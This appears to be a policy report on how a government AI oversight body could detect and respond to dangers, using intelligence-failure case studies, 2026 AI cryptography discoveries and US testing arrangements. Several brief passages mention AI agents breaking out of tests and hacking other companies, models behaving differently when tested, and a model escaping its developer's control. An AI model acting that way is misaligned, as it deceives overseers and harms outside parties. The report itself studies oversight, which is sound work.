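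Reviewers have questioned both the council's detection of dangers and its response to them. GAO's *Financial Stability* (2012) noted that collaboration could be hard because almost all the members represented independent agencies. The Regulatory Review's *A Perilous Path to Financial Stability* (2014) described another GAO finding, that the council might still not know about critical vulnerabilities.

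The Congressional Research Service found that the council's annual reports repeat many of the same topics and recommendations. The reports run to hundreds of pages and most often advise regulators to keep monitoring a problem or continue what they are doing. The treasury secretary effectively sets the agenda, so priorities change with administrations. Climate risk, for example, has gone on and off the agenda under the past three secretaries.

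The bank failures of 2023, to which interest rate risk contributed, show why follow-up matters. The council had identified this risk through synthesis and made recommendations about it, but putting them in an annual report did not ensure that banks or their supervisors dealt with the risk. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) suggested that the council examine how it follows up such recommendations, and found that it had no regular process for reviewing its own effectiveness.

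The council now also looks at AI. At its July meeting, members heard from an AI working group and received a quarterly review covering AI's effects on labour and capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). This work could be useful to a wider AI office, but the readout mentions no arrangement for sharing the results with one.

| Office | What it can demand | What it cannot force | Main weakness found |
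|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Intelligence Committee | Members take urgent assessments to ministers | Ministers to act | Never examined whether Iraq had disarmed |
| National Intelligence Council and director's office | Agencies follow common standards | In practice, the CIA to co-author | Weak sources in 2002, lost staff and authors since 2025 |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council and research office | Data, by subpoena if necessary | Regulators to accept most recommendations | Little urgency, no regular review of its own work |

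### Do challenge teams, competing assessments and dissents help?

A challenge team, often called a red team, argues against a draft. The WMD Commission wanted such teams to be "licensed to be troublesome" and to argue for less alarming conclusions as well as more alarming ones. It criticised the Team B exercise of the 1970s for arguing only for a harder line than the official analysts took. An AI office would need people who could argue that a frightening model was harmless, even if that made them unpopular.

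The commission thought challenge teams were an incomplete remedy at best, because they often test a judgement after analysts have formed it. A team might challenge the conclusion about Iraq's biological weapons without learning that almost all the evidence came from one informant, Curveball. The team would do better to start with his file and assume he was lying. Experiments with devil's advocates have had mixed results.

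The Iraq case offers somewhat better support for competing assessments. The commission judged that the dissenting agencies' positions were at least somewhat closer to the truth than the majority's, and the State Department's intelligence bureau came closest on the nuclear programme. But competition did little to correct the judgement about biological weapons, because the agencies all relied on the same few sources and the CIA had not shared its doubts about the source known as Curveball with analysts at other agencies. Two AI departments would have the same problem if they wrote separate assessments from one developer report.

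Competing assessments also make it easier for officials to choose the answer they want. Morgan Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, told Reuters that weakening joint institutions creates "little lily pads", so that everybody can pick one to listen to. Putting competing views in a single document partly avoids this, because readers at least have to see the views they don't like.

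Publishing dissent is easy, but the Iraq estimate already did it. Its readers still lacked a simple comparison of each agency's reasons, like the table on the aluminium tubes. The "most agencies" formula also gave every agency equal weight. One official complained to the commission that the FBI had the same vote as the Energy Department, even on subjects where one of them clearly knew more. An AI office should state which department has the relevant expertise and show when the majority has overruled it.

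The evidence for all these remedies comes largely from inquiries into failures, and we can't tell from them how often a challenge team would have talked analysts out of a correct warning. On present evidence, an AI office should trace sources and publish dissent in every assessment, but use challenge teams only when a mistake in either direction would have serious consequences, such as when deciding whether to ask a developer to delay a release.

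Dissent also depends on whether analysts feel safe writing it. Two former officials and a current one told Reuters that some American analysts now avoid assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of retaliation. The ODNI standards provide for an ombudsman who confidentially hears complaints about political bias. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures would not keep their names secret.

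## Can such a body keep a government from being surprised?

An oversight body can make surprises rarer and give a government more time to react, but it can't prevent them all. People who followed AI closely in 2025 and 2026 often foresaw which abilities models would gain but expected them to arrive later than they did. A government can tolerate this error if it has already decided what to do when signs of a new ability appear.

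### Listing the signs in advance

Intelligence agencies used a method called indications and warning to watch for a Soviet attack during the Cold War, and Harris and colleagues wanted the same method for AI. Analysts start with the feared event and work backwards to what would have to happen first, such as an army moving fuel to the border. They assign someone to watch for each sign and agree in advance how to respond to it.

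Suppose the feared event is that an AI system finds a practical way to break encryption that banks and governments use. In January 2026 an oversight body might have written this list:

| Sign | Who watches for it | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|
| A model solves mathematical problems that experts expected to stay open for years | Department that follows research | Ask cryptographers which encryption relies on similar mathematics |
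| A model breaks an experimental encryption scheme | Cyber department | Ask every developer what else its models have attacked, including failures |
| A model improves the best attack on a weakened version of a cipher in use | Cyber department | List the government systems that use the cipher and how long each would take to change |
| A developer replaces its own encryption ahead of schedule | Developer liaison | Ask why within a day |
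| A model finds a weakness in a cipher in use | Developer liaison and the NSA | Brief ministers, restrict the details, start replacing the cipher |

The early responses are deliberately cheap because most early signs will lead nowhere. The list also has to allow for how long each response takes. If a government needs four years to replace its encryption, it has to start at an earlier sign, because the last one will come far too late.

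This method only catches events that somebody has imagined. The list above probably looks better than it should, because it was written after most of the signs had appeared. A model can also gain an ability in a single training run that outsiders never see, without any visible preparation like the fuel an army has to move before every attack.

Some signs also become outdated. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. If a body watches for training runs above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a year later someone could reach the same ability with between a third and a sixtieth as many operations, and the body could miss it.

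### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, studied why the United States did not expect Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. That autumn they intercepted a message asking the Japanese consul in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of the harbor. In early December they learned that Japan had told several of its embassies to destroy their codes.

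In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Wohlstetter called such clues "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading material around them "noise". The Japanese government was also asking about ships in other ports, and plenty of evidence pointed to attacks on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. The right clues stand out only in hindsight, as with the damaged O-rings before the Challenger launch.

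Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned its commanders that war might be near. The army's commander in Hawaii thought sabotage was the main danger, so he had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to guard but also easier to bomb. Wohlstetter concluded that governments cannot count on a clear warning and should make plans that work without one.

Other scholars doubt that the signals existed. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, pointed out that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. Ariel Levite compared the attack with the Battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had read enough of Japan's naval messages to work out the target and the approximate date. If Kahn and Levite are right, better information would have helped more than better sorting of the information the government already had. This is an argument for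 an AI oversight body to get developers' internal test results before hiring more people to read the news.

### Are intelligence failures inevitable?

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that the most important ones usually happen when leaders receive a warning and do not believe it or act on it. Reforms meant to fix this create other problems. Analysts who warn more readily raise more false alarms, so leaders learn to ignore their warnings. If someone is made a permanent devil's advocate, people soon treat their objections as a formality.

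Israel's experience in 1973 shows how hard it is to avoid being surprised. In the spring, its army prepared for an Egyptian attack that never came. When signs of an attack appeared again in the autumn, Israeli leaders waited, and Egypt and Syria attacked in October. Egypt had held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that its real preparations looked like another exercise.

Betts's argument shows that some failures will happen, but is little help in estimating how many. He accepted that modest improvements were possible. Amy Zegart, who studied how the CIA and FBI worked before the attacks of 11 September 2001, blamed organisational faults that the agencies could have corrected. The unsent report about Khalid al-Mihdhar's visa supports her view, since a rule about unanswered requests might have got the report to the FBI. Famous failures are also a biased sample, because many successful warnings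 stay secret.

Surprise should be easier to avoid with AI than in Betts's cases in one respect and harder in another. Egypt was trying to deceive Israel, while an American developer usually has no wish to surprise its own government. But Egypt's generals knew their plan, and a developer may not know what its model can do until it has finished training and testing it.

### How many false alarms are worth one real warning?

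Suppose an oversight body receives 200 worrying signals a year, two of which point to real dangers. Its alarm rule catches 90% of the real dangers and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 198 signals. In an average year, it produces 1.8 correct alarms (2 × 0.9) and 9.9 false ones (198 × 0.05). About 85% of its alarms are false, even though the rule classifies about 95% of signals correctly.

A strict rule, which catches 60% of the real dangers and wrongly flags 1% of other cases, produces about three alarms a year. A minister can tolerate that number much more easily, but the strict rule misses four real dangers every five years, while the sensitive rule misses one.

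Over those five years, the sensitive rule catches three more real dangers and raises about 40 more false alarms, or about 13 for each extra danger. It is the better choice if missing a danger does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false alarm. The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. An extra week of tests does little harm, so 13 unnecessary weeks may be worth it to catch one dangerous model, but 13 unnecessary requests to delay a release would be much harder to defend.

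The sensitive rule also works only if ministers keep responding to its alarms. If they tire of false alarms and ignore half of all alarms at random, they will act on only 45% of the real dangers, and the strict rule would do better.

A second check can avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose a separate team examines every alarm from the sensitive rule, confirms 90% of the real ones and dismisses 80% of the false ones.

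| Rule | Real dangers caught a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 1.8 | 9.9 | 85% |
| Strict | 1.2 | 2.0 | 62% |
| Sensitive, then a second check | 1.6 | 2.0 | 55% |

The combination catches more than the strict rule without raising more false alarms, provided the second team does not repeat the first team's mistakes. It also takes longer, which matters if release is days away. All these rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones for AI, and an oversight body would need to record its alarms for years to estimate them.

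### Mythos Preview: the right danger, seven months early

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. The AI Security Institute had early access, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes, and could compare the model with others it had tested since 2023.

In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI later combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index and compared models with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

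Most of those tests measure whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It is less clear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so extra spending could explain much of the rise. In curl, data-transfer software that has been heavily checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

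IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points to earlier signs in the skills that models showed throughout 2025 and in a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters' median predictions for that year were mostly close, but that they underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points.

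thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, disputed that Mythos broke the trend at all, once you allow for its greater size and the time that had passed. On this view, the real break was that Anthropic could make models larger again. An official who knew the size of the model in training might have predicted the jump, and a developer liaison would be the natural person to find out.

Epoch AI also explains why some observers saw nothing unusual. Those observers had results from an early version of Mythos, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. Several tests were also so easy for both models that the scores could not show the gap between them. An oversight body that tested only the early version would have reassured its minister just before the jump in hacking ability.

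Governments mostly responded after the announcement. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were consulting authorities and security experts about the risks. The US executive order that called for a classified hacking test came eight weeks after the announcement. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

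Mythos was probably not a strategic surprise by the definition used here, since defenders had time to start fixing their software. But they had that time mainly because Anthropic held the model back. If another developer had put the same model on general sale in April, governments would have been writing their plans while attackers used it.

### Two discoveries about encryption

Encryption protects data with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. Powerful quantum computers, which do not yet exist, could solve some of the problems behind today's methods, so the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements in August 2024. Two of these, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

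In late 2026 two AI discoveries became public within a week of each other, and people easily confused them. One is Anthropic's lattice result, a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The other is that OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet today, and they have kept the details secret.

| Date in 2026 | Lattice result | Secret weaknesses |
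|---|---|---|
| Some time before December | | Both companies tell the US government |
| Before the public rumours | | The NSA asks both companies to restrict the research, according to press reports |
| 16 November | Anthropic shows its findings to several cryptographers | |
| 25–29 November | Rumours spread online | |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes four papers, and outside cryptographers publish an assessment | |
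| 2 December | | The NSA urges faster replacement of old encryption |
| 3 December | NIST says it still trusts its new standards | Britain confirms a new and valid discovery |
| 5 December | | The companies describe the discovery in a joint statement |

OpenAI and Anthropic say in their joint statement that they "promptly reported" the secret weaknesses to the US government. They do not name the agency or give a date, and they say they are deliberately withholding the exact timelines. According to the NSA, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*, several unnamed AI companies had come to the government to disclose details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the companies first contacted the NSA, CAISSI or someone else, or how many weeks passed between that contact and the public advice.

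Reports also differ on what the NSA asked for. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency asked both companies to suspend cryptography research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarises reporting based on the Financial Times, describes a milder request to confine the work to small teams in close contact with the agency.

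The dates for the lattice result are clearer. Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that Anthropic privately shared its findings on 16 November, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) similarly reports that researchers heard about them after a mid-November workshop. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government.

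### What the experts made of the discoveries

Twenty-one cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess the lattice result. They found that, at the sizes the new standards use, Anthropic's method would need far more computing power than earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. One member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, told ITPro that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few (*Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*). The group still advised people to use the highest security level they could and to combine cryptographic methods that rely on different mathematics.

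One reviewer told NPR that the result was a surprise "as a theoretical matter". Anthropic said in its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the work had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices that the two standards use.

Independent experts have not published a comparable assessment of the secret weaknesses, so the public has to rely on governments and the companies. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He agreed with the Americans that it was not an immediate and widespread threat.

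On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, as LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists* reported. A joint statement that day from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said the discoveries were not an immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true, but a hurried official who read only one might do far too much or far too little.

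The secrecy caused another problem. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* correctly reported that the warning followed Anthropic's lattice papers. A reader could easily conclude that the new standards were in trouble and that it was safer to wait, although the NSA wanted people to adopt them faster. The companies clarified three days later that the government had been referring to the secret weaknesses, which do not affect the new standards. Publishing an agreed sentence to that effect on 2 December would have told attackers very little.

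Congress also seems to have been short of information. Hours before Anthropic published, two House Democrats asked for a classified briefing with both companies and several agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

### Was the encryption discovery a surprise?

Whitehouse called the discovery unexpected but said it was broadly among the scenarios his agency had been considering. He added that 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. Governments' preparations for quantum computers turned out to help against an AI discovery, because the new standards use different mathematics. Under an American executive order from June 2026, agencies already had to speed up the move to these standards and plan for their most important systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, G7 Urge Post-Quantum Cryptography Action*.

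It is too early to say whether governments will be ready in time. The US federal deadline for completing the switch to quantum-resistant cryptography is 2030, while Britain wants its highest-priority services to switch by 2031 and everything else by 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic, which know what their models found, have brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will publish an earlier timetable for retiring the old methods, but NIST has not given the dates.

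At least two signs from the list above had been public for four months. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, described how Mythos Preview had helped researchers seriously weaken HAWK, an experimental digital signature scheme, and had found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Officials working from such a list would have spent August asking every developer what else its models had attacked, and some officials may have done so in secret.

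The government learned of the discovery because two American companies looked for such weaknesses and reported what they found. As the companies note in their statement, other laboratories could make similar discoveries. A foreign developer or a criminal group that did so would have no reason to tell the NSA.

### Most forecasters were too slow

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Todd found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

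| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year when AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | 2026 |

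Todd's forecasts were more aggressive than most. He says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a model improves steadily, going from 2% to 4% takes as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so a model with a low score can be close to reaching a high one.

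An oversight body could correct for this by cautiously moving its expected dates earlier. The forecasts in Todd's comparison mostly failed for the same reason, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to dozens. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd also thinks his own later revenue prediction, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may be too high.

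Dates are therefore a poor basis for a warning plan. An official who planned to review encryption in 2028, when models were forecast to be good enough at mathematics, would have been years late. If the plan had been to start the review when a model broke an experimental scheme, the review would have begun in July 2026, regardless of the forecasts.

### When the system knows more than its overseers

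Tests may understate a model's abilities, since models can behave differently when tested. Even when a model performs to its full ability, the overseers may struggle to judge the result.

Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* reports that Claude took about a week to develop its attack on the weakened version of AES, and that two researchers then spent nearly a month gaining confidence that it worked. If a model produced one such result a week, two reviewers working at that pace would have checked about three after twelve weeks, with nine still unchecked.

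Some results are much easier to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that anyone can run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result may come with a proof that a computer can verify, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right claim. A flawless proof about a weakened cipher does not show that the full cipher is unsafe. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) also cautions against reading too much into a verified proof.

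The review group assessed the lattice result quickly because it included many of the world's leading specialists. An oversight body could not afford to employ them all, but it could pay them to be available at short notice and clear some of them to see secret material. Chris Peikert, one member of the group, wants developers to give academic cryptographers access to their strongest models and to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones. Failed attacks would help an oversight body by showing which systems a capable model has tried to break.

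AI development can also move faster than reporting. If AI systems do more of the research that improves AI, several important advances could happen between two quarterly reports. Barnett argues that it may be difficult or impossible to know when governments are about to lose their ability to restrain AI, and recommends acting before the evidence is conclusive.

A very sensitive alarm rule makes sense for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as tracking where AI chips are. It is harder to justify for a long halt in development, unless the danger is many times worse than the harm from an unnecessary halt.

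### AI analysts, exercises and preparation

AI can help an oversight body watch for warning signs. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An analysis in July suggested that AI systems match superforecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the companies building these systems, estimates that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. At that speed, an oversight body could update its estimate for every sign on its list each morning.

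Superforecasters were among the worst at predicting AI progress, so AI systems that equal them offer limited reassurance on this subject. The same forecaster reports that the systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that people would make. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also lists conditional forecasts among the skills the systems have yet to demonstrate. Ministers need conditional forecasts to know how much the risk would fall if they asked for a delay.

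AI forecasters might be most useful for testing the warning list. Developers can restrict them to the information available on some past date and see what they would have predicted. An oversight body could give such a system its list and the documents from each month of 2025 and 2026, then count the real dangers it caught and the false alarms it raised. These counts would give the body its first rough measurements for the alarm calculation. The system's training data would have to end before the events, or it might remember them instead of predicting them.

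Exercises test what happens after a warning is raised. In November the National Cyber Security Centre launched a scheme in which trusted companies simulate attacks on critical organisations, according to a list of NCSC announcements. An oversight body could run a similar exercise on itself. The organisers would give the developer liaison a secret finding and time how long it took for hospitals to receive an instruction they could follow. They would also check whether two agencies described the danger differently, as happened on 2 December.

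Preparation helps even when the forecast is wrong. In the encryption case, the most useful preparation was to build systems that can switch encryption methods quickly. Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security firm Zscaler told MeriTalk that one measure of an organisation's readiness is how fast it can respond when official recommendations change. Organisations without such systems have to update each application and device separately, which can take years.

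Encryption is a favourable example, because experts had already designed the replacement. Nobody has a comparable defence ready for a model that escapes its developer's control, or for every virus that someone might make with a model's help. Preparation also depends on some foresight, since governments began replacing their encryption only because people had predicted that quantum computers would threaten it. An oversight body on a limited budget should favour measures that work against several dangers. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand for a week is safer against both criminals and AI systems that break into its network.

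## Who should the body answer to, and what powers does it need?

An oversight body close to the head of government is heard quickly, but the officials who listen can also tell it to keep quiet. A more independent body is easier to believe, because people are less likely to suspect politicians of editing its findings, but governments can ignore it more easily. Britain's AI Security Institute has a direct route to the prime minister. When its directors wrote to him in November, he published the letter and set up a cabinet committee. The International AI Safety Report can reach conclusions that governments dislike, but no government has to respond to it.

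A sensible compromise is to place the official who delivers warnings near the head of government and the people who run the tests elsewhere. A law should protect the testers' posts and their right to publish. In 2026 the United States began moving its civilian testers closer to the White House without giving them that protection.

### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

In April Collin Burns, who had previously worked at Anthropic, became director of the centre, then called CAISI, but he held the post for less than a week. The White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

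His successor, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that an unnamed official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

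The centre had meanwhile stopped publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reported in June that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The Journal's sources, all unnamed, also said the White House had made the centre take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did. The centre kept testing models and sharing results inside government.

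If the order caused the halt, the halt should have been short, since the administration finished the order's framework by early August. But the centre was still not publishing its research in November. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the centre had also missed out on a role in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

In October, a plan was reported to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser. According to Reuters, an unnamed White House official told the news site The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. An unnamed Commerce Department official claimed that the commerce secretary had invited the two men to co-manage the centre.

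In the last report, on 8 November, two former officials said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two wanted anonymity to protect current staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* did not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

The changes of director are on the record, but accounts of the order to stop publishing, the reasons for the changes and the new reporting lines come only from anonymous sources. Some of those sources may have had a stake in who controls testing.

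### Lost independence or more influence?

Critics quoted in the AP report worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy, and so neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Others told AP that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

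Both could be right. A centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director has little influence to lose. If one of its biologists found that a model could help make a dangerous virus, a direct line to Kratsios might save days. But the same biologist might hesitate to publish a result that contradicted a White House statement.

The informal reporting line is the most worrying detail. With a written one, investigators can later find out who received a draft and who asked for changes, whereas an official who suggests softer wording over the phone leaves no record.

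OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve and strengthen the centre. This suggests the centre's testers are competent, but a developer's support is weak evidence that a tester is strict. OpenAI may prefer a civilian office it knows to the NSA.

### The NSA sets the threshold and applies it

The NSA has more power over testing than CAISSI, and its independence is a different problem. It helps write the classified hacking test, and its director then makes the final decision on which models count as "covered". The Federation of American Scientists argued in an October memo by Mingyan Liu that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch mistakes.

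The NSA might mistakenly designate a harmless model and delay its developer by weeks, or fail to designate a dangerous one. Suppose a faulty setting makes one task in the test impossible, so every model scores too low. The people who built the test are unlikely to notice, because they expect the task to be hard, and developers can't point out the fault if they never see the test. Britain's testers had a misconfigured router in their hardest network, but outsiders could allow for it because the flaw was public.

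Liu's remedy, also set out in Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, is to bring in federally funded research centres, which contractors run for the government. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and a centre run by the nonprofit MITRE. The process would have five steps:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA write the test, as they do now.
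2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to one of the research centres.
3. The centre tests the model on isolated computers and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends a classified report saying whether the model exceeds each standard, falls short or needs more study.
5. The NSA director makes the decision.

The director could still overrule the assessors, but only with a written record in place. The government already does something similar for cloud computing, where outside assessors test each service and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

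Liu suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for 15 to 30 evaluations. That is roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million each. Even the cheapest version would cost twice CAISSI's whole budget. Liu argues that CAISSI shouldn't do the work because Congress has not expanded the centre's budget, and because the order keeps authority with national security agencies, of which CAISSI is not one.

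The body may find it harder to get enough time than enough money. If it takes four days to assign a model and six to write and read the report, 20 of the order's 30 days are left for testing. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some in the industry had wanted a limit of 14 days, which would have left four days for testing.

The research centres would also be more independent of developers than of the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need the developers' money. But the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) explains that they depend on federal funding and must maintain a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors them. Here the sponsor would be the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position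 before the Challenger launch. Liu concedes that the centres are not perfectly insulated, and Congress could insulate them better by paying for the assessments from a separate budget.

### Should access to models stay voluntary?

The Trump administration prefers to ask AI companies to cooperate rather than compel them. Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, opens by crediting America's lead in AI to its refusal to impose "overly burdensome regulation". In August Trump complained that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Reuters' *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. MeriTalk reported that Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, argued that slowing down would not stop other countries and that product liability law already holds companies responsible for what they release.

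Voluntary access can also start without an act of Congress, and officials can change its terms as models change. Kupor's point about foreign rivals is a serious objection to a long delay, but a much weaker one to a duty to report, because reporting need not delay anything.

Developers also get a large say in voluntary terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the White House accepted their request to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, without government interference. The request may have been reasonable, but the public had no chance to comment on it.

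A polite request can also get a partial answer. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other companies, dozens of House Democrats wrote to both for details. Both replied, but in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar complained that neither had disclosed enough. Casar is a strong critic of the industry, but the lawmakers had no quick way to get anything the replies left out.

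### Reports, inspections and subpoenas

A *legal duty to report* would burden developers the least. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require them to report a serious incident to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order to slow or shut down a system.

The bill also shows how easily such a duty can miss the incidents it is meant to catch. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the duty covers only incidents outside structured testing, involving systems a company offers to others. The hack began during a test of an unreleased model, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. A reporting duty for an oversight body should cover internal models and accidents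 during tests.

An *inspection right* would let officials look for problems the developer has missed or played down. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. Reviews would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. Gottheimer argued that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

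The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by 30 more. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model. This protects companies from an agency that stalls, but an understaffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. The bill would also make Liu's criticism more pressing, since release would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations.

A *subpoena*, a legal order to produce documents or testify, is most useful when the people issuing it already know what to ask. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI, suggests that Congress question company staff under oath about which models they are training now and whether any safety test was too embarrassing to publish. The new Democratic majorities have promised many subpoenas. But a subpoena can't produce results from a test that nobody ran, and engineers tend to say less once lawyers are involved.

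The ROOT CAUSE Act would protect that candour in investigations of cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. According to Executive Gov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, its proposed investigations board could not regulate anyone, and its findings would not make anyone liable. A majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, using published criteria.

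A warning body most needs mandatory reporting and the right to inspect unreleased models, because both can provide information before anyone knows there is a problem. Subpoenas are better kept for developers that refuse to cooperate. The power to block a release should probably belong to a different official, so that engineers are not talking to the person who could stop their product.

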